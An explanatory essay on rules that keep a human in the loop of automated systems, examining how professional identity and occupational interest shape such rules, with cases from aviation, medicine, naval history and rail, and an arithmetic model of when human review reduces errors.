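# Professional identity and the decision to keep a human in the loop

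## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop, and who decides?

Software can hold a military drone on course, but for years the US Air Force reserved its larger drones for rated pilots, officers who had qualified through its training for crewed aircraft. Regulators require two pilots in an airliner's cockpit, even though an autopilot flies most of a long journey. When software marks a suspected tumour on a scan, the finding has no standing in most hospitals until a physician signs the report.

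Many lines of work have rules that keep a human in the loop. The people whose work these rules protect usually defend them as safety measures, while the people who would save money without them usually call them featherbedding, or paying for labour nobody needs. Either side can be right about a given rule, and sometimes both are. Judging a rule requires knowing what the person is there to do, which the phrase "human in the loop" leaves unclear.

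### In the loop, on the loop, and the human requirement

The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. A human is *in the loop* if the machine's action takes effect only after a person acts or approves. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* describes this as inserting a human between the machine and the outcome of its work. A human is *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, a scan report that needs a signature stays unsent, while an air-defence battery in a supervised automatic mode keeps firing.

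In *Humans in the Loop*, a survey of how the law treats such arrangements, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use the term more broadly, for anyone involved in a particular decision alongside an algorithm. This includes people whom others would place on the loop, and people who rubber-stamp everything. Including the rubber-stampers is a good choice, because whether a person makes any difference should be settled by evidence, not by definition. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the person was there to prevent harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person was there to authorise grave actions. In machine learning, the person gave feedback for training the system, a sense that has no bearing on pilots or physicians.

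Whether a human counts as being in the loop also depends on how broadly one defines the loop. Crootof and colleagues use the example of a lift. If the task is moving the car to the requested floor, the machine does it alone and has replaced the lift operator. If the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. Similarly, an aircraft autopilot that follows a route by itself fully automates steering but does not automate the decision whether to divert round a storm.

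A *human requirement* is a law, regulation, contract or policy that forbids doing a task without a specified kind of person. It is a rule, whereas the loop terms describe how a system runs. A hospital may keep a physician in the loop when no rule compels it to, and a rule may put a pilot in a cockpit where, for hours at a time, the pilot is only on the loop. A human requirement demands both that somebody be present and that this person hold a particular qualification, such as being a rated pilot or a physician. People tend to defend these demands together, but evidence that somebody must be present does not show that the person needs that qualification, and the occupation's stake lies mostly in the qualification.

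Some requirements to keep a human in the loop are deliberate. Crootof and colleagues cite a count by the researcher Ben Green of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. They also describe a Colorado statute under which a trained person must review, and have authority to alter, any decision with legal effects that a government agency makes using facial recognition. Other requirements are unintended. The international road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 require every vehicle to have a driver able to control it, but their drafters were not thinking about software.

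### Four jobs for the required person

A human in the loop may be there to do the task, check each of the machine's outputs, stand by for emergencies, or sign so that someone is answerable for the result. Each role requires a different kind of evidence.

The human role that is simplest to explain is doing the task, as when a pilot lands in a crosswind or a radiologist reads a scan, using any machinery as a tool. A rule that reserves such work for a specified person is sound on safety grounds if that person does it better than the machine would, or better than a cheaper person with less training.

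Checking means that a person looks at the machine's answer before it takes effect. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS without that step. It flagged people for benefit fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and began to garnish their wages and tax refunds if they did not reply. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found a 93 per cent error rate. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not reliably measure the effect of human review, and review that leaves nearly half of the findings wrong is a weak safeguard. After a class action, the state nevertheless promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

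Standing by is hard because the person does little until the machine fails and must then take over at once. US road-safety regulators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before a crash, which is too late for any driver to do anything useful. Mitchell and colleagues cite what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more the machine does, the more the operator's skill and awareness decay, so the operator is least ready when they have to take over. A fair test of a standby person therefore has to measure how well they take over after a long stretch in which nothing happened.

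Signing is more about responsibility than performance. Crootof and colleagues call the law unsettled, but say that if a physician follows a diagnostic program's error, a court is more likely to hold the physician liable than the developer. That is reasonable if the physician has the time, information and authority to decide. A signatory who lacks these is what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame that would otherwise reach the system and its makers. In the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, for example, the display showing which station controlled the steering used type so small that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong one. The Navy found the captain at fault, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*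 (2025) argues that failures in such arrangements often lie outside the person's control, and that British and EU law concentrates on certain set-ups that may not achieve what lawmakers want. Someone can also be made answerable without a signature. IDx-DR, a program that diagnoses without a physician, comes with malpractice insurance.

One rule can cover several of these jobs. Under the two-pilot rule, both pilots have flying to do, each checks the other's work in real time (aviation calls this cross-checking), both are there in case the automation or a colleague fails, and the captain answers for the flight. A demonstration that software can fly the route addresses only part of this. In hospitals, the "human" in the loop is often several people. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023), which draws mainly on published literature about hospitals in England and Wales, describes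 oversight as something teams do. Senior doctors question juniors about their reasoning, specialists meet to agree on a treatment, and one named consultant is responsible for the patient.

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles in all, and several have little to do with getting the answer right. A person may be there to give reasons, to respect the dignity of those affected by the decision, to slow things down, or just to preserve the job. They call the last the "warm body" role, and they mention physicians, lawyers and fighter pilots as groups that press for a continued place. They also observe that this role puts the worth of the person in the loop above that of the people the system acts on, which is hard to justify if the doctors who keep their jobs injure more patients. Few rules would state such a purpose openly, so an observer has to infer it.

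### Who writes the rule

Human requirements sit in at least six places, and the people with a say differ from one to the next.

| Where the rule sits | Example | Who has the main say |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Human review of facial recognition in Colorado | Legislators, and organised groups that can offer them votes or money |
| Regulator's rule | Two pilots in an airliner | Agency officials, with airlines, manufacturers and unions lobbying them |
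| Licensing law | Only certain professionals may write a prescription | Legislators and licensing boards, where practitioners often sit |
| Union contract | A clause fixing the number of pilots on a flight | The union and the employer; passengers have no seat at the table |
| Payment rule | An insurer pays for a scan reading only if a physician makes it | Insurers and public health programmes, with medical societies advising |
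| An organisation's own policy | The Air Force's choice of who may fly its drones | Senior leaders, who may belong to the occupation themselves |

Several of these layers can apply at once. If a regulator dropped the two-pilot rule, an airline's contract with its pilots might still require two in the cockpit. A hospital with a legal right to let software report without a human might find that no insurer would pay for the report.

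In medicine, the profession itself has much of the say. Morgan and colleagues list the General Medical Council, the Royal Colleges, medical trade unions, training bodies and disciplinary tribunals among the organisations that shape who may practise in England and Wales. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, even the courts judge the standard of care by what a responsible body of fellow practitioners would accept. In the United States, the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank critical of licensing, says people active in an occupation commonly control the board that oversees it. Practitioners have often helped shape the statutes as well. *The Professional Association and the Legal Regulation of Practice*, an older study of American licensing laws, drew on long interviews with insiders and identified, for each profession it covered, at least one person who had taken an active part in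 influencing the legislation.

None of this makes the rules bad. Radiologists know more than anyone else about reading scans, and a regulator would be foolish to ignore them. The problem is that they also have a stake in what the rules say.

### Why occupations want such rules and employers usually do not

The central term for this contest is the sociologist Andrew Abbott's *jurisdiction*, an occupation's recognised claim to be the one that may do a certain kind of work. A review of Abbott's 1988 book, also titled *The system of professions*, identifies the book as distinctive because it defines professions wholly by how they apply expertise in competition with one another. They compete over problems that expertise can solve, and a new technology can weaken an existing claim or create new work to claim. One profession may take over work from another, as psychotherapists did from clergy, or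 the two may reach a settlement, as lawyers and accountants did. In these terms, an automatic system unsettles the boundary of a jurisdiction, and a requirement to keep a human in the loop sets such a boundary by rule.

Sociologists who follow Max Weber use the term *social closure* when a group uses credentials or licences to keep others out of an occupation and reserve its rewards for members. Smyth's *What is a Profession?* compares this Weberian tradition with a functionalist one, which holds that professional autonomy serves the public interest. Both accounts predict licences and reserved tasks but differ on who benefits, so the existence of a human requirement doesn't show which account is right.

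The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase. A rule can be worth a great deal to each member of an occupation but cost each customer very little, so the members have good reason to organise, while the customers have little reason even to find out about it. Stigler expected every occupation with enough political power to seek control over entry. He also expected groups to oppose substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine, and as building unions did when they used building codes against labour-saving materials. An autopilot or an image-reading program is a substitute in the same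 sense.

His evidence on occupations was thin. He tested whether US states licensed eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians, earlier where the occupation was larger and more concentrated in cities. More than half the coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were not robust. A comparison across professions better supported his point that businesses have reason to oppose licensing the people they hire. In ten licensed professions, an average of 39.7 per cent of members worked for an employer, against 88.5 per cent in seven unlicensed ones. He added that a small occupation working for a few employers in one industry will have difficulty getting a licence. By that reasoning, physicians, who serve a scattered public, should find it fairly easy to win a costly requirement to keep a human in the loop, and airline pilots, who face a few large airlines,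 should find it hard. If pilots win one anyway, either they have organised unusually well or the safety evidence is part of the reason.

Another reason not to assume capture comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that the theory fits trucking and occupational licensing but finds that it does not easily explain the health, safety and environmental regulation that spread from the 1970s. A requirement to keep a human in the loop resembles both kinds of regulation, because it reserves work for an occupation and its stated purpose is safety.

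Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how people can support the same regulation out of principle or for profit. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, took the name from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on principle, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close. Yandle thought such coalitions were most successful when a real public concern provided cover for the profitable rule. He listed protection from technological change among the things that industry and labour want from regulators. Regulators also benefit from a simple, uniform rule, because it gives them fewer chances to make a mistake and is easier to enforce. For example, an inspector can count the pilots in a cockpit at a glance, but needs far longer to find out whether they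 cross-check each other properly.

The bootlegger and the Baptist are different people in Yandle's story, but in a cockpit or a radiology department they are often the same person. That pilot or physician would lose if the rule were repealed, and also sincerely believes, partly because of their professional identity, that repeal would lead to deaths. Pointing out the motive therefore does little to show whether the belief is correct, since a belief can be both convenient and correct. Yandle's theory offers no way to tell which beliefs are correct, and it fits a great many cases. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called it "crude" and noted that others had used it to explain everything from antitrust to the North American Free Trade Agreement.

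Employers and manufacturers also have a stake in the decision, and they usually benefit from removing the human, since employers save on wages and manufacturers sell the machine that replaces the worker. Crootof and colleagues argue that where the law doesn't address the question, people are removed by default because machines are faster and cheaper. In the first three months of 2020, YouTube took down more than 6.1 million videos, about 5.7 million of which were flagged automatically. But regulation can give developers a reason to keep a physician in the loop. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a US statute of 2016, software that advises a health professional will probably escape regulation as a medical device if the professional can review the basis for the advice. Duke University's team worked closely with regulators to make sure that its sepsis-warning system qualified for this exemption.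 Liability can also give manufacturers a reason to leave the final decision to a physician or a driver, who may then face the lawsuit instead, even if they had little chance of changing the outcome.

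## How does professional identity shape what people will let a machine do?

Professional identity is a person's sense of who they are as a member of an occupation, including which tasks make them a real member of it. Its effects are hard to observe separately because it usually influences people in the same direction as pay and job security, but at one large bank in Germany the effects could be distinguished.

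Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, interviewed 53 loan consultants and managers at a bank and 11 people at the firm that supplied its lending software. The software decides on private loans of up to $100,000 and sets the terms. Consultants enter the customer's details and pass on the decision, which they cannot change. The bank was short of qualified consultants and preferred to keep the staff it had, so few of them had reason to fear dismissal. Most of the experienced consultants still felt deskilled. They had thought of themselves as problem solvers, and one had chosen the work because it felt like being a mayor or a pastor, but now they felt like data entry assistants. Colleagues who had moved up from the front desk did the same job and liked the software because it had allowed them to become consultants.

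Worry about pay is harder to rule out than fear of dismissal, since a skill that a short training course can replace will probably earn less in the long run. But concern about bad loans does not explain the consultants' reaction. The bank had blamed its high default rate partly on their subjective decisions, and defaults fell after it introduced the software. Some experienced consultants still worked out which entries the software did not verify, and falsified them. One described changing a customer's time in Germany from one year to two, which could turn a refusal into an approval. A consultant who admitted to outsmarting the system said the reason might simply be that the customer seemed nice, and that the motive was perhaps "to get back a certain capability".

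An honest judgement about risk should change when the evidence changes, and a worry about pay should ease if the employer guarantees it. A concern about professional identity can remain after both. Radiologists may soon be in the consultants' position. Knowable Magazine reports that software now matches or exceeds their performance, yet their numbers are growing and should rise by at least 26 per cent over three decades. A radiologist could have secure work for life and still lose the part of it that made them feel like a radiologist.

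### How an occupation comes to favour its own skill

Professional identity starts with selection and training. The historian David Mindell points out in *Human and Machine in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) that people acquire a skill slowly, often from others who have it, and that those who share a skill form societies, set standards and control who belongs. Trainees learn how to do the job and which part of it counts. The historian Morison (1950) gives an example from American steel. Of ten companies that adopted the Bessemer process between 1864 and 1871, nine imported English workmen who already knew it. The tenth, Cambria, used Pennsylvania farm boys. The nine led at first, but the process kept changing and the English workmen resisted each change to the method they had mastered. By the end of the 1870s, Cambria was well ahead. The companies must have differed in other ways too, so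 this is more an illustration than a test.

Promotion rewards the skill an organisation favours. Gunnery officers had little standing in the US Navy of the 1890s. After 1903, when new methods had made gunnery matter, they became some of the most powerful people on a ship, and promotion lists soon reflected their new standing. Any machine that changes which skill matters also changes who gets promoted. *Unifying Air-Mindedness* (Tsougas and Bledsoe, 2025) recounts how aviators kept control of the US Air Force because aircraft remained its preferred means of fighting.

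The people who rise this way later judge the machines that might replace their skill. They are often the best qualified to do so, but they have also spent their careers learning to value that skill. This might not matter much if the evidence were clear, but early trials of a machine are usually small and rarely match the conditions of real use. Someone who is sure that the human skill is essential will look hard for flaws in a trial that favours the machine and accept one that favours the human with little scrutiny. They can do this in good faith and are unlikely to notice it.

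### A gunnery test on dry land

In Morison's main case, senior officers got such a trial badly wrong. Before 1898, a naval gunner set his gun at a fixed elevation, waited for the ship's roll to bring the target into his sights, and fired slightly early to allow for his reaction time. Morison calls this kind of gunner an "individual artist". Percy Scott, a British captain, changed the gearing so that the gunner could keep the gun on the target throughout the roll, and remounted the telescopic sight so that it no longer recoiled into his eye. Gunners became technicians whom the navy could train to a fairly uniform standard.

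Accuracy improved greatly. In 1899, five American ships each fired at an old lightship for five minutes from 1,600 yards and scored two hits in total, both on the sails. Six years later, one gunner hit a 75-by-25-foot target fifteen times in a minute at the same range.

William Sims, an American lieutenant, learned the method from Scott in 1900 and sent thirteen reports on it to Washington over two years. At first nobody replied. When Sims circulated copies to other officers, the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the guns, answered that American equipment was as good as the British and that continuous aiming was impossible, though some ships were already doing it. In the bureau's experiment, five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not move it fast enough to cancel out a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. But the bureau ran the experiment on solid ground at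 the Washington Navy Yard, where the crew had to swing the gun's whole weight. At sea, inertia helps, because the gun tends to keep its direction while the ship rolls beneath it.

After that, officials called Sims an egotist and a falsifier of evidence. He wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in 1902 and put him in charge of target practice.

Morison thinks the officials sincerely disbelieved the results, and were also protecting equipment they had designed and a way of life they had grown up in. The Navy had just won the Spanish-American War with the old method, which seemed to prove its worth, although only 121 of some 9,500 shots had hit anything. Morison is just as critical of Sims, who wanted "scalps or nothing" and had made rebellion his identity, so that self-respecting opponents could hardly give way. The case shows how an institution can fool itself with a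 test, but gives little indication of how often this happens. Morison chose a reform that turned out to be right, and few historians write about the useless devices that the same bureau may have been right to reject. The practical lesson is about who runs the test, since Morison concluded that the deadlock broke only because someone from outside naval society had the power to break it.

### From battleships to aircraft

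The Navy went through something similar when aircraft threatened the battleship. People joked in the 1920s that officers defended the battleship because it made a more comfortable home. Morison suggests that, from one point of view, there may be no better argument. A navy's routines, rituals and loyalties had developed around the ship.

Hallgren (2019), in *Technological Identity and Autonomous Systems*, read what officers of the period published in the Navy's professional journal, *Proceedings*. Admiral William Benson could not "conceive of any use the fleet will ever have for aircraft". Others found a way to accept aircraft through Alfred Thayer Mahan's doctrine of sea power, which had made the battleship central. One naval aviator argued in 1942 that air power was simply sea power with new weapons.

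Hallgren, who was training as a naval aviator, infers that this reading of Mahan eased the transition and recommends the same approach for drones. The evidence for that inference is weak. Much of the writing dates from after Pearl Harbor, when the Japanese attack had largely settled the argument, and some writers used Mahan to claim that aircraft made the battleship more important than ever, so the doctrine could not show which side was right. As a current example, Hallgren suggests that the Navy could present an unmanned tanker to fighter pilots as more flying hours and no more refuelling duty. Pilots would probably welcome that because it leaves them the part of the job they care about, but it offers nothing to a pilot whose fighter is being automated.

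### Who flew Apollo

The astronauts came largely from test flying, and in the 1950s test pilots already felt threatened because engineers had built a fleet of ballistic missiles that flew without pilots. One member of the test pilots' professional society complained in its journal of an effort "to design man out of the cockpit", and another predicted that the large missile would be only a passing phase. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of Mindell's book *Digital Apollo* describes an argument over whether pilots in space would be "airmen" or mere "chauffeurs".

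They tried to settle the question with data. One of the main purposes of the X-15, a rocket plane, was to find out what a human pilot could do at the edge of space, and about half of the programme's publications dealt with control systems, the pilot's role or the link between the two. The official conclusion was that the pilot's capability "remains undiminished in all of the key problem areas". In practice, redundant automatic systems made re-entry easy to master, and the pilot became largely a monitor. Neil Armstrong and colleagues ran simulations in which pilots steered a multistage rocket by hand from the launch pad. They argued that astronauts should be allowed to fly the Saturn rocket, writing that a pilot carried as a passenger "can be very expensive cargo".

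The pilots lost that argument. Computers flew the launch, the journey to the Moon, the entry into lunar orbit, the return and the re-entry, while astronauts kept a share of the docking and the landing. This division made some technical sense, since engineers had years of missile experience with automatic launches and nobody had landed a person on the Moon. The job titles made less sense, because NASA changed them from Pilot, Co-pilot and Systems Engineer to Commander, Command Module Pilot and Lunar Module Pilot, so that everyone was a pilot, although the Lunar Module Pilot would fly only as a backup.

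Mindell's *Digital Apollo* (2008) recounts that in all six Moon landings the commander took over from the automatic system and landed with his hand on the stick, although the stick still sent its commands through software. The people aboard contributed to safety. Computer alarms in the last minutes of Apollo 11's descent required human intervention, and on Apollo 14 a change to the computer's program in flight got round a faulty abort button. But crews also caused problems. Jim Lovell wiped the computer's memory on Apollo 8 by pressing the wrong button, and engineers at MIT, which had designed the computer, blamed the Apollo 11 alarms on equipment that the crew had forgotten to switch off. NASA presented the Apollo 11 landing as a skilled human's victory over fallible automation. No crew let the automatic system finish a landing, so nobody can say whether it would have landed safely.

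Preparing for manual landings was also dangerous. Three of the jet-powered training vehicles crashed, and one nearly killed Armstrong before his mission. NASA wanted to ground them, but Armstrong came back from the Moon insisting that they were the closest thing to the real landing.

Political aims mattered here as well as pilots' pride. NASA's administrator, James Webb, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had argued that people in space captured the world's imagination as machines could not, so a human landing was part of what the government was paying for. Airline passengers and hospital patients are paying for something else. The Soviet programme had the same political motive but relied much more on automatic control, which annoyed many cosmonauts. In *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Manned Space Program*, Slava Gerovitch concludes that both countries' approaches came out of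 bargaining between engineers, pilots and officials, and that neither followed inevitably from the technology.

### What studies of AI at work have measured

Most recent research on identity and AI relies on what people say they feel. In *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022) surveyed 164 medical students and 42 physicians between 2017 and 2019. Participants read about Sherlock, an imaginary system whose treatment advice agreed with leading tumour boards 90 per cent of the time. The survey distinguished the fear that physicians would lose recognition as experts from the fear that they would lose capabilities such as autonomy and control over care. Fear of losing capabilities predicted resistance directly, while fear of losing recognition predicted it only through a more personal sense of being diminished.

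This suggests that physicians mind losing the work more than losing the prestige, but the measure has a problem. One item counted as a threat to capabilities is the fear that physicians using the system would be "less able to treat their patients well". A physician whose only objection was that the system endangered patients would score as threatened. The survey therefore cannot separate a threat to identity from an honest judgement about risk, which is the distinction that matters most for deciding whether to trust the profession's advice.

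It is also unclear who feels most threatened. Students scored higher than physicians on both resistance and threat in this survey. But in *Dual dimensions of artificial intelligence use among medical academia*, a 2025 national survey, medical staff were more likely than students to agree that AI devalues the profession. *Health Care Professionals' Concerns About Medical AI and Psychological Barriers*, a 2025 review, describes a Swiss survey of 170 people in which students saw AI as a threat to radiologists, while the radiologists were more afraid of losing turf, or jurisdiction in Abbott's terms.

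Evidence about what people do is scarcer than evidence about their attitudes. The finding about the bank's consultants does not rest on attitudes alone, because they admitted to falsifying entries and the software supplier told the researchers that it could see them doing it. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied radiologists at work in three departments of a major US hospital, which used AI tools to look for breast cancer and lung cancer and to estimate bone age. The tools often disagreed with a radiologist's first opinion and gave no reasons. In one department, the radiologists developed ways of probing the tool's answers and regularly used those answers in their final judgements. In the other two they did not, and the answers made little difference to what they decided.

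All of these people were radiologists at the same hospital, so professional identity alone cannot explain why some used the tools and others ignored them. How much they could find out about an answer seems to have mattered a good deal. Depending on how accurate the tool is, a careful physician may also be right to set aside an unexplained answer. An employer who sees staff ignoring a machine should consider these possibilities before blaming their egos.

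Professional identities can also change. Mindell notes that some pilots objected when instruments began to replace flying by feel, but instrument flying later brought them prestige and let them fly long-distance routes in bad weather. Strich and colleagues cite research in which librarians first disparaged internet searching, then made it part of their expertise. Pilots and librarians both had something new to master, but the bank's software left experienced consultants very little, which may be why some of them started cheating it.

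### Duty, discipline and refusal

The attachment to a profession that makes people resist a good machine can also make them careful. An opinion piece in Commercial UAV News, a trade publication, argues that an airline pilot and a drone pilot may have the same legal authority, but only the airline pilot has absorbed aviation's habits of disciplined communication and responsibility for lives. It predicts accidents where the two cultures meet. It gives no data, but there is some indirect evidence from the bank. The newcomers there, who had never made lending decisions, were happy to hand responsibility to the software. One said that "you can't actually make mistakes", and another liked being able to show customers the refusal and end the discussion. They could not overrule the software, and probably would rarely have done so even if the bank had let them.

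Professional identity matters most when doing the job properly puts the professional at risk. A pilot who refuses to take off in an unsafe aircraft, or a physician who refuses to sign a report, annoys the employer and may be punished, while the benefit goes to strangers. Pay and job security favour going along, but a person who believes that a real pilot would not fly that aircraft has a reason to refuse. Sims, a junior officer, bypassed his entire chain of command, partly because he wanted his profession to be better at its work. None of these studies counts refusals, so the size of this benefit is unknown, but a comparison that leaves it out will understate the human's usefulness.

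Whether professional identity helps or harms safety depends largely on what people identify with. Morison complained that naval officers identified with a gunsight, a ship or a rebellion when they should have identified with the country's defence. He wanted organisations to define their larger purpose and teach it to everyone. Test pilots had partly made this shift. The astronaut Michael Collins wrote that a squadron pilot could fall in love with his aircraft, but a test pilot had to stay objective and judge what it was good for. That training did not stop test pilots from wanting to fly the Saturn by hand, but it led them to argue for it with simulations, which engineers could examine and reject.

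## How can one tell whether a rule follows safety evidence or occupational interest?

In August 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, a US appeals court, upheld a federal rule that requires at least two crew members on a train, with some exceptions. The rule is the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), and the case is *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, called the ruling "an important victory for railroad safety". The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* describes the rule as issued "under the guise of safety". Either could be right, because a regulator might well write the same rule whether it followed the evidence or gave in to a union.

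Studies of many rules at once also leave the question open. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) traces how licensing spread across states and occupations. An occupation was significantly more likely to be regulated in a state where it had a professional association. Among occupations regulated before 1940, licensing also came earlier where existing workers probably faced more competition. Both findings point to occupational interest, but an association may also inform the legislature about real harm. The paper concludes that public and private interests both contributed.

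A rule that an occupation promotes out of self-interest can still improve safety. In the early twentieth century, American doctors competed with midwives for births. They blamed midwives for puerperal fever, an infection behind nearly half of all deaths related to childbirth, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Studies from the time suggested that mothers attended by a doctor died more often than those attended by a trained midwife. The licensing laws that followed saved lives, although this history alone would probably make them look like a case of capture. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared states before and after they began to license midwives, and found that licensing cut maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. They found no such link with deaths from tetanus, or from sepsis unrelated to childbirth, so better hygiene in general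 is an unlikely explanation. The doctors seem to have been wrong about who was more dangerous, but the licensing they had pressed for helped by setting standards for midwives. The result doesn't support abolishing midwifery, which would have served the doctors better.

### Five tests

Five tests help to work out what a rule rests on, though none is decisive alone.

One test is whether occupations with different stakes judge the same machine differently. If radiologists reject a program that the surgeons who rely on their reports would accept, something besides the shared evidence is probably influencing them. Prostate cancer specialists show a similar split over treatments rather than machines. *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (2000) surveyed more than a thousand US specialists about men with cancer confined to the prostate. For a typical patient with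 more than ten years to live, 93 per cent of urologists, who operate, preferred surgery, while 72 per cent of radiation oncologists thought surgery and radiation equivalent. Both groups reported giving patients similar estimates of the risks of complications, so disagreement about those risks does not explain the gap. *Two specialists two recommendations* followed 108 real patients, and the two specialists agreed on treatment for only 33 of them. The reason may not be money, since each specialist has also spent years watching one treatment succeed. The test shows that a group's stake or experience is affecting its advice, but not which group is right.

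A position based on evidence should also change when the evidence changes. *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* (Raichand, Dunn and colleagues, 2017) examined 50 reviews published over fifteen years. The share of favourable conclusions neither rose nor fell in that time. Clinicians reached a favourable conclusion 63 per cent of the time, and other authors 32 per cent. New studies may have been as mixed as the old ones, in which case nobody had reason to change their conclusions. A better test is to ask each side in advance what result would change its mind. If a union cannot name a safety record that would justify a one-person crew, or a railway cannot name one that would make it bring back the second person, that side is not arguing from evidence.

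Another clue is whether a rule requires a check that works or a member of a particular occupation. When the US rail regulator first proposed a two-person crew minimum in 2016, both main rail unions wanted it to require that the second person be a certified conductor, as the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Staffing* (2019) records. Certification may be a reasonable proxy for skill, but a rule can require the skill directly. For overseeing automated software work, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer finds. It also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and it treats an operator who never overrides a fallible machine as not reviewing at all. Members of an occupation who cared only about safety would have little reason to oppose a rule that admitted anyone who passed such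 tests, though a regulator may still prefer job titles because they are easier to inspect.

The most informative comparison is usually between places with the rule and places without it, or between the years before and after its repeal. The midwifery study made this kind of comparison for a rule's introduction. CLEAR's *Research*, a notice for licensing regulators, describes a study of a repeal that affected Uber drivers in Houston. Drivers who entered after deregulation were indistinguishable from previously licensed drivers in passenger ratings and driving behaviour. The result is more convincing because Uber sends whichever driver is nearby, so the researchers could treat the matching of passengers to drivers as close to random. Neither measure would detect very rare events, such as an assault by a driver. Repeals also tend to come first where the work is easiest to do without the required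 person, so a good result in one place may not hold in another.

It also matters who produced the evidence and who paid for it. In the train dispute, the railways' trade association funded two studies by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, one of which concluded that one-person crews appeared at least as safe as larger ones. About 1,400 individuals, most of them current or former crew members, wrote in support of a crew requirement. One conductor described separating a train that was blocking a road crossing so that rescuers could reach an injured teenager. Each kind of evidence has its own bias, because a trade association need not publish an unfavorable study, and crew members are more likely to write in about a rescue than about a day when the second person made no difference. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said it had seen numerous cases in which both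 members of a two-person crew made mistakes and failed to prevent an accident.

In the mammography reviews, six of the eight conclusions from authors who declared a financial interest were favourable, compared with ten of the 32 from authors who declared none. Eight conclusions are a small sample, and an author with a financial interest can still be right. Funding is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the analysis rather than ignore it.

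### When does a check reduce errors?

For a person who reviews a machine's outputs one by one, simple arithmetic can replace much of the argument. Let *m* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Two kinds of error remain after review, the machine errors that the reviewer missed and the new errors that the reviewer introduced:

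error rate after review = *m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*f*

Review lowers the error rate only if the errors it removes, *mc*, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − *m*)*f*. This happens when *m* is greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*).

Suppose that a reviewer catches 40 per cent of the machine's errors and wrongly overrules 1 per cent of its correct outputs. Review then reduces the total number of errors only if the machine's error rate is above 0.01/0.41, or about 2.4 per cent. If the machine is wrong 2 per cent of the time, 10,000 cases contain 200 errors. The reviewer corrects 80 of them but spoils 98 of the 9,800 correct outputs, which leaves 218 errors and raises the error rate from 2 to 2.18 per cent. If the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the same reviewer lowers the rate to 3.95 per cent.

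A requirement for human review can therefore be sound when a legislature passes it and harmful a few years later because the machine has improved, even if the reviewers are as good as ever. Members of the occupation can fairly reply that reviewers can improve too. If they cut their wrongful overrules to one in a thousand, the break-even point drops to about 0.25 per cent. It is important to measure *c* and *f*, as researchers have done for doctors, but they are easy to leave out. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) deliberately assumes that human reviewers are always correct, to keep its analysis simple. On that assumption *f* is zero and review can never raise the error rate, but whether review can raise it is the point in dispute.

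Whether review helps also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If an error that the reviewer removes is *w* times as harmful as one the reviewer adds, review reduces harm when *m* is greater than *f*/(*cw* + *f*). Suppose that all of the machine's errors are missed tumours, all of the reviewer's errors are false alarms, and a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Then *w* is 10, and the break-even point for the first reviewer falls from 2.4 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. At a machine error rate of 2 per cent, review still increases the number of errors, but it cuts the harm by about a third. If instead the machine's errors are mostly false alarms and the reviewer sometimes dismisses a real tumour while clearing them, *w* is one tenth, and review does more harm than good unless the machine is wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. People who disagree about a check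 may therefore agree on every measured rate and differ only over how bad each kind of error is.

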